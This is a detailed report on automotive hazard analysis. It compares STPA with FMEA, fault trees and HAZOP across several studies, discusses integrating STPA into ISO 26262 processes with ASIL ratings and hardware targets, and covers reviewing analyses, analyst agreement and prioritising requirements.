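With this arrangement, an unusually good group or an unusually easy system would help all three methods. The students attended a one-hour lecture on safety engineering, then had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. They didn't know what the researchers expected to find. At the end of each session, the group combined its members' work into one list of safety requirements for the software, so the experiment produced nine lists.

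| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements listed | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 40.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in the share of requirements were all statistically significant at the 5 percent level, with a p-value of 0.021 for STPA against FMEA. STPA also took significantly longer than the other two methods. The students didn't find any of the methods significantly harder to understand or use, but they considered STPA more suitable than FMEA for finding software requirements.

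This is better evidence for STPA than the braking trial provides, but it's weaker than the p-values suggest. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", and define it like this:

> Recall = requirements listed with one method ÷ requirements listed with all the methods

Recall normally means the share of a known set of right answers that somebody found, but here there was no such set. The three averages add up to exactly 100 percent, which suggests that a requirement found with two methods went into the total twice. If each distinct requirement had counted once, any overlap would have pushed the sum above 100. The measure therefore compares the lengths of the lists, and a group could have improved its score by splitting one requirement into three.

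Shares of a fixed total also depend on each other: if STPA's share goes up, at least one other method's share must go down. The statistical test assumes independent observations, and it was run on only three values for each method, so the p-values are hard to rely on.

The measure of coverage may favour STPA for a different reason. The researchers sorted the requirements into types such as missing input, wrong output and missing feedback. They took these types partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from the list of control flaws in Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. STPA analysts use the same list to look for causes, so STPA could be expected to do well on this measure. FMEA still came fairly close, with 63 percent to STPA's 70.

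The researchers called STPA less efficient for taking longer, which is somewhat unfair because the students also produced more with it. They spent 23 percent more time on STPA than on FMEA but listed about 36 percent more requirements, or roughly 10 percent more per minute.

Fault trees were at a disadvantage because they are designed to explain one chosen event, not to produce a broad list of requirements. The experiment also counted only software requirements, so it didn't test whether STPA would find a corroded connector or a shared power supply. Only one of the three systems was part of a car.

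Students with two hours of training may not behave like professionals. STPA gives a beginner a fixed set of questions to ask about each command, whereas a good FMEA relies more on knowing how components tend to fail. An engineer who has spent ten years on brakes might therefore gain more from FMEA than these students did. The experiment can't confirm this, because only five of the students had any background in safety analysis.

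### Lane centering as a comparison

The Volpe team had a different purpose, which was to produce a good set of safety requirements, so it combined its methods. The same team did all the analyses, and what the analysts noticed in one could easily have influenced the next.

The two methods produced nearly the same hazards. The five hazards from the HAZOP also appeared in the STPA with slightly different wording, and the team merged the STPA's sixth hazard into one of them.

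The study's scope explains part of this agreement. Becker and colleagues left out cases in which the sensors misread the road without an electronic fault, where STPA would probably have added the most. The exclusion was reasonable for a study of functional safety, but it makes the close match weak evidence of how the methods would compare if those cases were included.

The team didn't apply this limit strictly. Its STPA includes a case where the control module mistakes a skid mark for a lane marking, and one of the final requirements is that the system must detect perception failures, including those caused by weather, lighting, skid marks and debris.

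This requirement is one of the 26 that the team calls "additional". The other 47 are functional safety requirements. Most of those tell the designers to detect faults, to keep the system working or bring it to a safe state after a fault, and to warn the driver in time. One of them, for instance, requires the hardware to meet its targets for single-point and latent faults. The 26 additional requirements are more varied:

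| Subject | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's controls, handovers and alerts | 7 | An alert must not make the driver panic or become confused |
| Data sent to the control module | 4 | The lane sensors must report often enough |
| Overlapping or conflicting requests | 3 | The module must have a strategy for dealing with conflicting requests to engage and disengage |
| Security | 3 | The car must detect unauthorised access to its data network |
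| Physical surroundings and packaging | 3 | Components must resist heat, moisture and interference |
| Calibration | 2 | The car must check the calibration of critical sensors periodically |
| Stability and sideways acceleration | 2 | Lane centering must not make the car unstable |
| Perception | 1 | The system must detect perception failures |
| Software code | 1 | The developers must verify that the code is correct |

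The study gives inconsistent accounts of where its 73 requirements came from. According to its abstract, they all came from STPA, but according to its summary, they came from combining the FMEA and the STPA. A later chapter adds that the team drew on MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety, for the additional 26. The lists of requirements don't record which method led to which entry, so the study doesn't support crediting the older methods with the 47 and STPA with the 26.

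The requirements about the driver and about conflicting requests, up to ten of the 26, seem most likely to have come from STPA, because the FMEA has no entry for the driver and the context tables bring out conflicts. The requirements about physical surroundings could have come from either method, since the FMEA also lists moisture and interference as causes. Some of the 47 also have little to do with broken parts. They include the requirements to keep the reference path within a safe region of the lane and to show the driver clearly whether lane centering is on.

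Later parts of ISO 26262 may cover the 26, so they aren't a measure of what the standard leaves out, either. Verifying software code, for example, is a normal part of software development under the standard. The team also gave each of the 26 a safety goal and an ASIL, as it did for the 47.

### What the counts depend on

The largest difference in any of these studies is between the 211 potential faults in the lane-centering FMEA and the 1,005 causal factors in the STPA. Both totals depend on how finely the team divided up the causes, so the nearly fivefold difference doesn't measure relative thoroughness. The team had expanded STPA's list of guidewords from 17 to 26.

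The team linked 656 of the causal factors to the module's steering commands and only 55 to the driver taking back the steering, mostly because a steering command depends on many sensors, wires and connectors. The larger number doesn't mean greater danger, since a driver who doesn't take over in time can cause just as bad a crash.

The number of hazards each method found would mean more if the total were known, but none of these studies had a complete list. A method biologists use to count animals can give a rough estimate of the total. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many fish in a second catch are marked. The same reasoning applies to hazards if two analysts work independently and every hazard is equally easy to notice.

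In the table of matches for the braking trial, there are 30 distinct hazards. STPA found 22 of them and FMEA 19 (after merging the FMEA entries that correspond to a single STPA hazard), and both found 11. STPA therefore found 11 of FMEA's 19, or 58 percent. If it also found 58 percent of all the hazards, the total is:

> 22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38

This would mean that both analysts missed about eight hazards. If the two doubtful pairs of entries count as matches, the trial found 28 distinct hazards, 13 of them with both methods. The estimated total then falls to 22 × 19 ÷ 13, or about 32, and the estimated number that both analysts missed halves to about four.

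Both estimates are probably too low, because some hazards are hard for anyone to notice and two analysts can overlook the same kinds of hazard. Neither list includes any human errors. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but it warns the driver and then waits for a response. A driver could plausibly misunderstand the warning, or brake too gently and so switch off the automatic braking.

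### The method or the analyst?

We can't calculate how much of the difference in the braking trial came from the analysts. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that two people who start with the same information will probably get different results, but say there is "little or no chance" of this problem in their own study because both analysts had enough experience. This is hard to accept, because experienced people also disagree, and one analyst had up to five years in research while the other had 20 in industry.

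Who did the analysis seems to have affected the results a lot. Beer specialises in software testing, and several of the hazards that only he found are ones a software tester would think of, such as mishandled event queues, a slow operating system and an attacker who imitates a sensor. An STPA analyst with the same background could also have found them.

The student experiment is the best evidence that the method matters too. STPA's share of the requirements varied little across its three lists, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, although a different group wrote each list about a different system. Its average lead over FMEA was larger, at 11.7 points. For beginners, the choice of method therefore seems to have affected the length of the list more than the choice of group did. However, each list combined the ideas of seven people, which would even out individual differences,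 so a single analyst's results would probably vary more.

Sulaman and colleagues propose repeating their trial with teams of three or four analysts for each method and having more experienced analysts compile a full list of hazards as a benchmark. It would also help if the people who match the results didn't know which method produced each entry.

An even simpler addition would be a second analyst who uses the same method on the same system. A company that already does FMEA might see that STPA added 11 hazards in the braking trial. Before paying for an STPA, it would want to know how many of those 11 a second person doing an FMEA would have found. These studies don't show this, because none of them had two people or groups independently apply one method to one system.

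## Using both methods in one vehicle project

A company that follows ISO 26262 can't replace its hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) with an STPA, because STPA gives no ASILs and no failure rates. It can add STPA to the process, but its engineers then have to decide what each STPA result counts as under the standard, when to do each analysis, and who deals with the findings that ISO 26262 doesn't cover.

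### Matching the terms

Mallya, Pantelic and colleagues (2016), in *Using STPA in an ISO 26262 Compliant Process*, checked whether an STPA already produces each output that the 2011 edition requires from a HARA. Their example is a plug-in hybrid car's battery management system, which connects the battery pack to the rest of the car by closing switches called contactors.

| STPA | Nearest term in ISO 26262 | Battery example | Main difference |
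|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Harm | A collision that injures people or damages vehicles | Harm covers only injury and damage to health |
| Hazard | Hazard | The car slows down unexpectedly | ISO 26262 requires malfunctioning behaviour as the cause |
| Constraint on a hazard | Safety goal | The battery system must supply power when required | A safety goal has an ASIL |
| Unsafe control action | Malfunctioning behaviour, in many cases | The battery controller closes the contactors too late | The command may follow its specification, or come from the driver |
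| Constraint on a command | Functional safety requirement | The controller must close the contactors within a set time of the request | ISO 26262 also asks for details such as the safe state |
| Loss scenario | Cause of a violated safety goal | The controller can't process its signals fast enough | STPA includes causes without a failure |

The control structure is also useful in the HARA because it supplements the written item definition with a diagram of what the item controls and what it depends on.

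STPA has no counterpart for five of the required outputs: the hazardous event, its severity, exposure and controllability, and the ASIL. Mallya and colleagues added these after identifying the hazards. They paired the unexpected slowing with driving on a highway, where another car could hit the hybrid from behind at high speed, and rated this event S3, E4 and C2. The ratings add up to 9, so the safety goal is ASIL C. They conclude that STPA needs only "modest augmentation", meaning that engineers can add the missing outputs without changing STPA itself.

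*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* is less optimistic, stating that engineers must modify the terms and assumptions of both STPA and HARA before they can transfer results directly from one to the other. The battery example doesn't really test this disagreement, because a controller that closes its contactors too late is malfunctioning under almost any definition. A lane-centering module that switches itself off, as designed, while the driver looks away is harder to classify. Engineers who copy that hazard into the HARA stretch the standard's definition, but they may lose track of the hazard if they leave it out.

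The losses in an STPA can also be broader than the harm covered by the HARA. Limiting the STPA to injuries from the start removes this mismatch, but it leaves out cases like the stranded rental cars. Engineers could instead keep the other losses in the STPA and mark them as outside the HARA.

### STPA before the risk assessment

In a project on a fully automated car at the German supplier Continental, the analysts did the first two steps of STPA before the HARA. The control structure helped them define the item, and they used the STPA hazards as the starting list for the HARA. They then paired the hazards with driving situations, rated them and wrote safety goals. After that, they returned to STPA and used the driving situations to look for unsafe control actions and scenarios.

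Returning to STPA after the HARA is useful because analysts have to choose the right variables for the context tables, and the HARA provides some of them. At Continental, the HARA's situations gave the analysts a variable for road type, with six values that included highway, intersection and parking. A HARA is less likely to provide variables inside the control module, such as whether the reference path is good.

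The project produced 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. The number of hazards looks far too high, since Leveson and Thomas recommend about seven to ten. One listed hazard, that the car lost steering control because it received the wrong torque value, combines a hazard with one of its causes. The length of the list matters more here than in a pure STPA because engineers have to rate every hazard. If they rated each hazard in ten driving situations, 176 hazards would need 1,760 sets of ratings, compared with 100 for ten hazards.

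This order suits a new kind of function, for which nobody has a reliable list of malfunctions and the boundaries of the item can still change. It is also reasonable when several systems control the same movement of the car. In *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), who all work for the Chinese carmaker BYD, put everything that moves the car sideways into one control structure, including front and rear steering, lane keeping and stability control. They argue that engineers who analyze these systems separately, as in a conventional project, may overlook how the systems interact. The disadvantage is presumably that someone has to maintain a model that spans several departments.

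A company that starts using STPA should still keep its old HARA for comparison. Abidi Nasri's (2018) bachelor's thesis, *Application of STPA methodology to an automotive system*, combined the two methods in an 11-step process and applied it to a Daimler cruise control that the company had already analyzed. The thesis arrived at 18 safety constraints, six of which corresponded at least partly to earlier safety goals. But one of the six earlier goals it lists, that the car must not start moving by itself in the wrong direction, matched none of the constraints. The thesis's hazard definitions covered wrong driver commands and unintended changes of speed but did not mention direction.

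### STPA beside FMEA

The Volpe team did more of the work in parallel. It used the early part of its STPA to check the hazards from its HAZOP, then rated the combined list and wrote the safety goals. It used the rest of the STPA alongside a functional FMEA to derive its requirements.

This arrangement suits a company that already has a HARA it trusts, for instance because it is developing a new version of an existing lane-centering system. The existing safety goals and ASILs can stay, and the FMEA team can work much as before. Because engineers can link both the failure modes and the unsafe control actions to the same goals, they can compare the two lists. If the FMEA includes a sensor failure that makes the module steer too far and the STPA has no scenario for it, they can add one.

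If STPA reveals a new hazard after managers have approved the safety goals, the team may be tempted to fit it into an existing goal. The Volpe team could reasonably merge its sixth hazard into the bad handover, but merging would be harder to defend if the hazard had a higher ASIL than the goal it joined. Mallya and colleagues point out that analysts sometimes discover new hazards while linking unsafe control actions to known ones. A company could allow for this by finishing the third step of STPA before it approves the goals, even if it leaves the loss scenarios until later.

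### One merged worksheet

*A Novel Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Approach* (Chen, Jiao and Zhao, 2020) combines both methods in one table. The table lists each unsafe control action in the column where an FMEA would normally list a failure mode. Other columns contain the causes, the constraints, the accident, the hazard, the driving situation and the ratings that determine the ASIL.

Their example is a system that estimates how much fuel is in the tank and warns the driver when it is low. Without a warning, the car may stop unexpectedly on a wet highway and another vehicle may hit it. They rate this S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C. They arrange the causes in up to five layers. For example, an electrical fault in the sensor may cause a wrong reading, which gives the software the wrong fuel level as an input. The software then estimates the level wrongly, and the display shows too much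 fuel. The layers connect a dangerous command to a particular part, which makes it easier to decide which supplier must meet which requirement.

A merged worksheet probably works best for a small system with a known design and one team. Its weakness is that the heading "failure modes" leads people to think about failures. Nearly all the causes in the fuel example are faults, bugs or wrong values. None is a driver failing to notice the warning, although one resulting requirement is that the system "should warn one time". An analyst who had drawn the driver as a controller would probably have asked what happens if the driver is looking at the road when the warning appears.

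The worksheet also has no obvious place to record a conflict between two commands that are each correct. Engineers could add one column for the other controllers involved and another for what the driver believes, or they could check every arrow in the control structure against the worksheet.

### From an unsafe control action to an ASIL

Engineers assign an ASIL to an unsafe control action by rating the hazard it leads to, as in any HARA. One unsafe control action in Abidi Nasri's thesis is a "plus" command, which the driver uses to raise the cruise control's speed. Abidi Nasri rates it ASIL C at an intersection, in urban traffic and on a highway, B while parking, and A off-road and when setting off. The command as a whole gets the strictest rating, ASIL C.

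Rating every command this way takes a lot of work. The thesis found 26 unsafe control actions but rated only two of them, and covering all 26 in six situations would have taken up to 156 sets of ratings. It is quicker to rate the hazards and give each command the rating of the hazard it can cause. This is also safer in one respect, because a mild rating for one command can't weaken a requirement that the safety goal makes strict. If two commands lead to very different outcomes, engineers can split the hazard and write two goals.

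The context of a command can also distort the rating. In the battery example, closing the contactors late is dangerous only when the combustion engine isn't available to drive the car, but Mallya and colleagues took the more cautious approach of rating exposure for highway driving in general. Counting only highway driving without the engine would have given ASIL B instead of C, if that situation were rare enough for E3.

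Analysts disagree about exposure. The Continental project rated a loss of steering on a highway S3, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL C. The Volpe team and Mallya and colleagues both rated highway driving E4, which would have raised the steering hazard to ASIL D. STPA doesn't help settle this disagreement, but it can identify hazards that would otherwise be left out of the ratings. *A Model Based Framework for Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) proposes using STPA this way when engineers have to justify an ASIL.

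Drivers' commands are the hardest to rate. The thesis applied the ASIL C of the driver's "plus" command to a requirement that the car must not show the driver too low a speed. One of the two Daimler experts who evaluated the method objected that the measures ISO 26262 prescribes for each ASIL are largely specific to electrical and electronic failures. Zhong and colleagues give drivers' commands no ASIL. In one of their examples, a driver who has just taken over from the automated system stops steering too soon on a bend and hits a concrete barrier. They mark this only as a SOTIF issue.

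Both solutions go too far. Engineers cannot develop a driver to ASIL C, so rating the driver's action means little. But if the driver steered badly because a software fault delayed the handover alert, the alert needs an ASIL. The Volpe team rated bad handovers ASIL B or D. Engineers can therefore leave the driver's command unrated and assign an ASIL to any electronic function whose malfunction could cause that command.

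### Meeting the hardware targets

Engineers can use STPA to identify which hardware the targets apply to, but they still need failure analysis to show that the hardware meets those targets. In Zhong and colleagues' STPA, one unsafe control action is that the automated driving computer doesn't steer when it needs to, and a possible cause is a hardware failure inside the computer. The resulting requirement is to carry out a hardware safety analysis, find the failures that could have this effect, and add monitoring and a backup. Another possible cause is a loss of power, for which the requirement is two independent supplies. Engineers then have to do a dependent failure analysis to check that the supplies are independent.

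In practice, engineers can use the unsafe control action as an event near the top of a fault tree, or as an effect in the FMEDA. They must still add up the failure rates for the whole safety goal. Suppose that two commands could violate an ASIL D goal, steering the wrong way and steering for too long. Residual hardware faults cause the first at a rate of 6 FIT and the second at 7 FIT. Each is below the limit of 10 FIT, but if the faults are all different, the goal's total is 13 FIT and the design misses its target. If faults with a combined rate of 4 FIT can cause both commands, engineers should count them only once:

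> 6 + 7 − 4 = 9 FIT

The design would then meet the target if double failures add less than 1 FIT. Giving each unsafe control action its own limit of 10 FIT would make the target meaningless, because an analyst could loosen it by splitting one command into several.

Zhong and colleagues also consider FMEA better than STPA for this work. In a table comparing the methods, they rate FMEA's focus on component reliability as "excellent" and STPA's as "medium", although they favour STPA overall.

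### What the standards say about STPA

ISO 26262 neither requires STPA nor rules it out. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a set of slides from an engineering consultancy, describes the standard as a framework that specifies what engineers must do but not necessarily how. Mallya and colleagues say the 2011 edition suggests FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP for deriving functional safety requirements. Chen and colleagues worked with the 2018 edition and treated STPA as a way to produce the outputs the standard requires. A company that uses STPA therefore has to show an assessor those outputs, including the ratings and the hardware metrics.

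ISO 21448 lists STPA among its suggested methods, and SAE International has published a recommended practice for STPA, J3187. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and builds on both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is relevant when a trained model causes an unsafe command, for example because its training data included too few examples of a certain kind of bend. In Germany, a volume on risk analysis from VDA QMC (2025), the car industry association's quality centre, has separate sections on STPA, FMEDA, fault trees, HARA and HAZOP.

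The third edition of ISO 26262 is now a formal draft. According to ISO (2026), a 12-week ballot on Part 5, on hardware, opened on 14 October 2026, so it should close in early January 2027. The Part 5 draft keeps the hardware metrics and the evaluation of random failures. ISO opened the ballot on Part 10, the guidelines, on the same day. Both drafts remain limited to malfunctioning behaviour and exclude the systems' "nominal performance". If this scope survives, STPA findings that involve no malfunction will still need to be handled outside ISO 26262.

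The publication date is still uncertain. In July 2026, Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) predicted the formal draft for the end of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. The ballots have since opened about a year ahead of that schedule, which makes older forecasts of publication in 2027 look more plausible.

Part 3, which contains the HARA, may be renamed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level", the title given in *ISO/WD 26262-3*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Items are also becoming harder to define, because carmakers are moving functions from separate control units to central computers. HORIBA MIRA asks how engineers should define the item and the scope of their safety work in such a car. One possible answer is to group systems by the movement they control, as the BYD engineers do, though they still have to assign each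 requirement to a particular system.

### Sorting the findings

Engineers should sort the causes of an unsafe control action, not the action itself, because one command can go wrong for reasons that belong under different standards. Zhong and colleagues also put a SOTIF label on the actions, but it doesn't separate them. All three of their rated examples get a "yes", even a steering controller that turns the wheels when nobody has asked it to. Their labels for the causes are more useful. These are some of the reasons they give for the automated driving computer not steering when it should:

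| Cause | Label |
|---|---|
| Hardware failure in the computer | Functional safety |
| Driving model trained on too little data | SOTIF |
| Strong backlight hides the road from the camera | SOTIF |
| Unclear message leads the driver to switch the system off | SOTIF |
| Camera lens deteriorates with age | Functional safety and SOTIF |
| Attacker alters the sensor data | Functional safety and cybersecurity |
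| Stability control turns the car against the steering | Apparently none |

A company can easily lose track of a finding like the one in the last row. Stability control and the steering may both be meeting their specifications, so the functional safety team can say that nothing has malfunctioned, and the SOTIF team can reply that no sensor has misread the road. The engineers can fix the conflict between the two systems before settling that argument.

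A workable rule is to label each cause according to whether something malfunctions, the function or its sensors are inadequate for the situation, a driver could foreseeably misuse the function, or an attacker could produce the cause. A cause can have several of these labels. If it has none, it stays on the same list under a label such as "other product safety", with a named person responsible. The start button that lets a driver switch off the engine in Drive and the clash between auto hold and engine stop-start would both belong there. The Volpe team's 26 additional requirements are a precedent for keeping such findings on the list.

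Engineers also need to analyze each remedy again, however they labelled the cause it addresses. Zhong and colleagues consider an automated system that receives wrong navigation data, a cause they label SOTIF. Their remedy is to compare several sources and, if the data look unreasonable, to reduce the system's operation or leave automated mode. Leaving automated mode can itself create a hazard, because nobody is steering if the driver is reading a message at that moment.

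## Checking whether an analysis is good enough

A finished hazard analysis may have hundreds of rows, and a reviewer who took no part in it can't redo them all. The reviewer can learn more by tracing a few entries from the hazard to the safety measure than by counting rows, looking for the kinds of mistakes that tend to recur throughout a document.

### Faults in an STPA

The control structure should be checked first, because the later steps depend on it. If its boxes have names like "gateway" and its arrows have labels like "data bus", it is probably a wiring diagram. Leveson and Thomas recommend labels that name the command or information, such as "power on/off", rather than the button or cable that carries it. A reviewer can also ask what each controller in the diagram decides. A gateway that only passes messages decides nothing, so it isn't a controller. Analysts who have drawn a wiring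 diagram should redraw it from each controller's responsibilities, adding the commands and feedback the controller needs.

Analysts sometimes give an unsafe control action's result instead of its context, as in "the control module steers too far, resulting in a collision". The only constraint that follows is that the module must not cause collisions, which engineers already knew. The reviewer should ask when the same command would be safe. If the entry doesn't make this clear, the analysts need to add the conditions that make the command dangerous.

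A harder fault to spot is a context that describes a controller's belief, such as "disengages when it wrongly believes that the driver is attentive". The wrong belief is one cause of the unsafe command, and a team that writes it into the context may never consider a module that disengages because its specification requires it to. Reviewers should also ask for the reason behind each "not applicable". For a command with a size and direction, such as a torque request, they should look for entries covering commands that are too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

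If the scenarios list only broken parts, the reviewer can ask the analysts how the car could still leave its lane when every part meets its specification. Other scenarios stop before explaining the cause. Leveson and Thomas mark their aircraft-braking scenario as unfinished until it explains why the controller doesn't receive the landing signal. "The module doesn't receive the lane position" is also unfinished, because the cause could be worn road markings or a loose plug, which need different remedies.

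When an analysis leaves out the driver's beliefs, the driver usually appears as a box with entries such as "driver fails to take over". For each entry, the reviewer should ask what the driver thinks is happening and what the car did to suggest it. For example, the driver may think lane centering is still on because the symbol on the display hardly changed. The reviewer should also ask whether anyone has checked that real drivers form these beliefs, at least the ones that an important requirement depends on.

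### Faults on the ISO 26262 route

Copying functions from an old project saves time and is reasonable if the new system is similar. It becomes a fault when the copied list includes functions the new car lacks or omits ones it has gained. If a team used the Volpe list of 24 lane-centering functions as its template, its own list would also omit the status display. According to an article in Autonomous Vehicle International, engineers can't move a solution to a new or expanded domain without an impact analysis, meaning a partial HARA. The reviewer should therefore ask for a comparison of the old and new item definitions, with the consequences of each difference. For example, a change from Level 2 to Level 3 automation affects every rating that relied on the driver watching the road.

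It is hard to prove that someone chose an exposure or controllability class to reach a convenient ASIL. Warning signs include driving situations split more finely for one hazard than for the others, a low controllability class with no evidence about drivers, and a rating that fell after the engineers saw what it would cost. ASIL B ratings deserve particular attention because the target for random hardware failures becomes mandatory at ASIL C.

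Reviewers can ask for earlier versions of the ratings and the reason for each change. They can also ask how the ASIL would change if exposure or controllability were one class higher. If the higher class would lead to a stricter ASIL and the team has only an opinion to support the lower one, the team needs driving data or a test with drivers who don't expect the fault. Written rules make ratings more consistent, but not completely. *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) warns that a set of rules must be exhaustive or sufficiently explained, because otherwise people interpret the rules differently and the ratings vary.

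FMEA rows often stop at an effect such as "signal lost" or "module resets", so a reader can't tell whether anyone could get hurt. Sulaman and colleagues explain that the effect of a failure at one level should become a failure mode at the next level up. For example, a drifting resistor might make the yaw rate sensor read low, causing the control module to request too much steering and the car to leave its lane. The reviewer should be able to trace this chain from any row to a safety goal, or to a reason why the failure is harmless. One of Sulaman and colleagues' example effects, "system is unreliable and potentially unsafe", would not pass this check.

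A fault tree assumes independence if it multiplies probabilities at an AND gate without explaining why the failures are independent, and calling the components redundant doesn't explain it. The reviewer should ask for the dependent failure analysis and check that it covers shared power, software, wiring routes, suppliers and maintenance. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) describes how analysts built a control structure around the redundant features of a nuclear plant's safety equipment and found 13 potential common-cause failures in one part of it. If an analysis of a car with duplicated components lists no common causes, it is therefore probably unfinished.

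### Why nobody can prove completeness

An analysis can pass all of these checks and still omit a hazard. Reviewers can check the results against the model they came from, for example by confirming that the analysts considered all four types of unsafe control action for every command. They have no comparable way to check the model itself against the real world. The model, whether it is a control structure, a list of functions or a parts list with failure modes, can leave out something that nobody has thought of.

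An omission matters most when it happens early. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Skoglund and colleagues call a complete set of safety goals the key to ensuring that automated vehicles are safe. If a goal is missing, engineers won't derive its requirements or test the car against them, however carefully they do the rest of the work.

*Traceability* means that each entry has a recorded link to the entries it came from and the ones that came from it. In an STPA, a reviewer can follow these links from a loss to a hazard, an unsafe control action, a scenario and a requirement. According to Leveson and Thomas, an unsafe control action that seems important but leads to no listed hazard may mean that a hazard is missing. A hazard with no unsafe control actions linked to it is just as suspicious. Engineers can also use the links to find what to revisit after a design change. But checking links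 may not reveal that an analysis left out the driver, because the entries it does contain can all be linked correctly.

Having a second team repeat the analysis independently is a better test of omissions. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) defines repeatability as whether different analysts reach the same results with the same method on the same system. It also points out that analysts' perspectives affect the control structure, which strongly influences every later step. The two teams should therefore compare their control structure diagrams before their tables. If only one diagram includes a path from the driver to the brakes, that may explain dozens of differences between the tables.

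A company could have a second team repeat part of the analysis without seeing the first team's results. The part could be one command, such as disengaging lane centering, or one function in the HAZOP. Anything that only the second team finds is a gap in the first team's list. Matching results are encouraging, but both teams may have missed the same thing.

### How far analysts agree

There is little evidence on agreement between analysts, and much of it comes from outside the car industry. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) compared four methods against a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. However, only one analyst applied each method, the same weakness as in the emergency-braking trial. When researchers tested whether analysts got the same results on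 a second attempt, STPA's reliability was only weak to moderate, and two related methods did no better.

Pooling analysts' results seems to help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested another method that looks at whole work systems. Individual participants' findings matched an expert analysis poorly, but their combined findings matched it significantly better. This is a good reason to have people work separately before they meet, since a group that starts together may follow the first confident suggestion.

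*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure for ISO 26262 ratings that looks much better. Two functional-safety engineers reviewed 3,000 cases from industrial HARAs and agreed on about 90 percent of the entries. But they had trained on the same definitions and difficult examples, and they were reviewing existing analyses. Two teams starting from scratch would probably agree less often.

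Any such percentage also depends on what counts as the same finding. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built software to compare STPA results from different language models. Their first version matched entries by identifier and reported 100 percent disagreement when the models used different names for the same controllers. A later version compared the words in each entry and worked better. For losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints, however, its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a comparison by meaning. A company that compares two teams should have someone read the unmatched entries before it concludes that the teams disagree.

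### Too many results

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA has taken much less time and far fewer resources than the older methods. In the student experiment in Stuttgart, however, STPA took more time. Neither finding shows what a company would spend, because somebody also has to act on the results. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues, 2025) says that an STPA of a complex system can yield a few thousand requirements. Standard STPA doesn't rank them. Combining methods can add to the volume of results. In the nuclear analysis, 196 unsafe control actions led to 1,184,652 cut sets, even though the analysts ignored combinations of more than six events.

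Chen and colleagues belong to a group at the University of Warwick that developed two ranking schemes while working with the UK Civil Aviation Authority on electric aircraft that take off vertically. The first scheme, from El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, ranks unsafe control actions before anyone looks for their causes. It starts with this product:

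> Severity-impact factor = severity of the worst loss (1 to 20) × impact of the controller (1 to 6)

Experts then score each unsafe control action for disruption, criticality, how hard it is to detect, its effect on other organisations, and likelihood. A computer varies the scores at random by up to 10 percent, 1,000 times, to see how stable the ranking is. Each action's final position on a five-by-five grid depends on both the product and the experts' ranking. Of 318 actions, 110 came out as high priority.

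The controller's impact depends on its height in the control structure. The regulator gets 6 because its decisions affect everybody below it, and the aircraft's commander gets 1. Multiplying impact by severity can therefore rank a less severe failure higher. If the regulator approves a scheduled flight too late, the severity is 4 and the product is 24. If the commander requests a landing too late in poor visibility at a busy aerodrome, people could die, so the severity is 20, but the product is only 20. The experts' scores correct the order in this case by putting the landing request well ahead. In a car, the same rule would give the lowest impact to the controller closest to the wheels, so a car company should leave this factor out.

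El Badaoui and colleagues say that the simulation makes the ranking more objective, but it only tests changes of 10 percent. Two of their experts ranked the same pair of unsafe control actions in opposite orders, and on a three-point scale, the difference between a 2 and a 3 is 50 percent. The simulation is useful for identifying rankings that are close to a tie, but it can't show which expert is right.

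The second scheme, from Chen and colleagues, ranks the requirements. Each gets a score with four weighted parts: 40 percent for the type of remedy, 30 percent for whether existing regulations cover it, and 15 percent each for time and cost. Removing a cause through design scores higher than warning people about it or training them. The scheme then multiplies the score by the priority of the unsafe control action.

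Multiplication can hide a severe outcome here too. In one unsafe control action, an aircraft is waiting in the air with its battery nearly empty, and air traffic control clears it to continue too late. The severity-impact factor is 140, and the highest in the published examples is 160. But the experts ranked this action low, and the published numbers fit a conversion that turns every sufficiently low ranking into zero. The product is therefore zero, and the requirement to limit communication delays has the lowest priority. Existing regulations cover that requirement, which may justify doing it later, but the zero would have put it last whatever the severity.

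The most useful part for car companies is the simpler step of merging duplicate requirements. Chen and colleagues reduced 432 requirements to 202 this way, while keeping the links to every unsafe control action and cause. One requirement, to confirm that documents have arrived, came from three unsafe control actions and had a different priority for each. A merged requirement like this should keep the highest priority, just as an ISO 26262 safety goal keeps the strictest ASIL. Chen and colleagues describe their scheme as still aviation-oriented and leave a version for cars to future work.

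### Does ranking bring back the old problem?

Leveson and Thomas reject failure probabilities for software and people, so in their view an expert who calls a software error "unlikely" is only guessing. Ranking by such guesses could give low priority to the hazards that STPA was meant to reveal.

El Badaoui and colleagues try to avoid this by defining likelihood as a score of 0 if existing regulations mitigate an action and it is unlikely to occur, and 1 if they don't and it is likely. They stress that the score isn't a probability from historical data, but an expert still has to judge whether a regulation works well enough to make the action unlikely.

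Engineers have to start somewhere, so it is reasonable to rank unsafe control actions to decide the order of the work. A bad guess then causes only a delay. In the aircraft project, however, the team at first derived requirements only for the two highest classes. If work stopped there, nobody would look for the causes of the rest, and a wrong guess could hide a hazard permanently.

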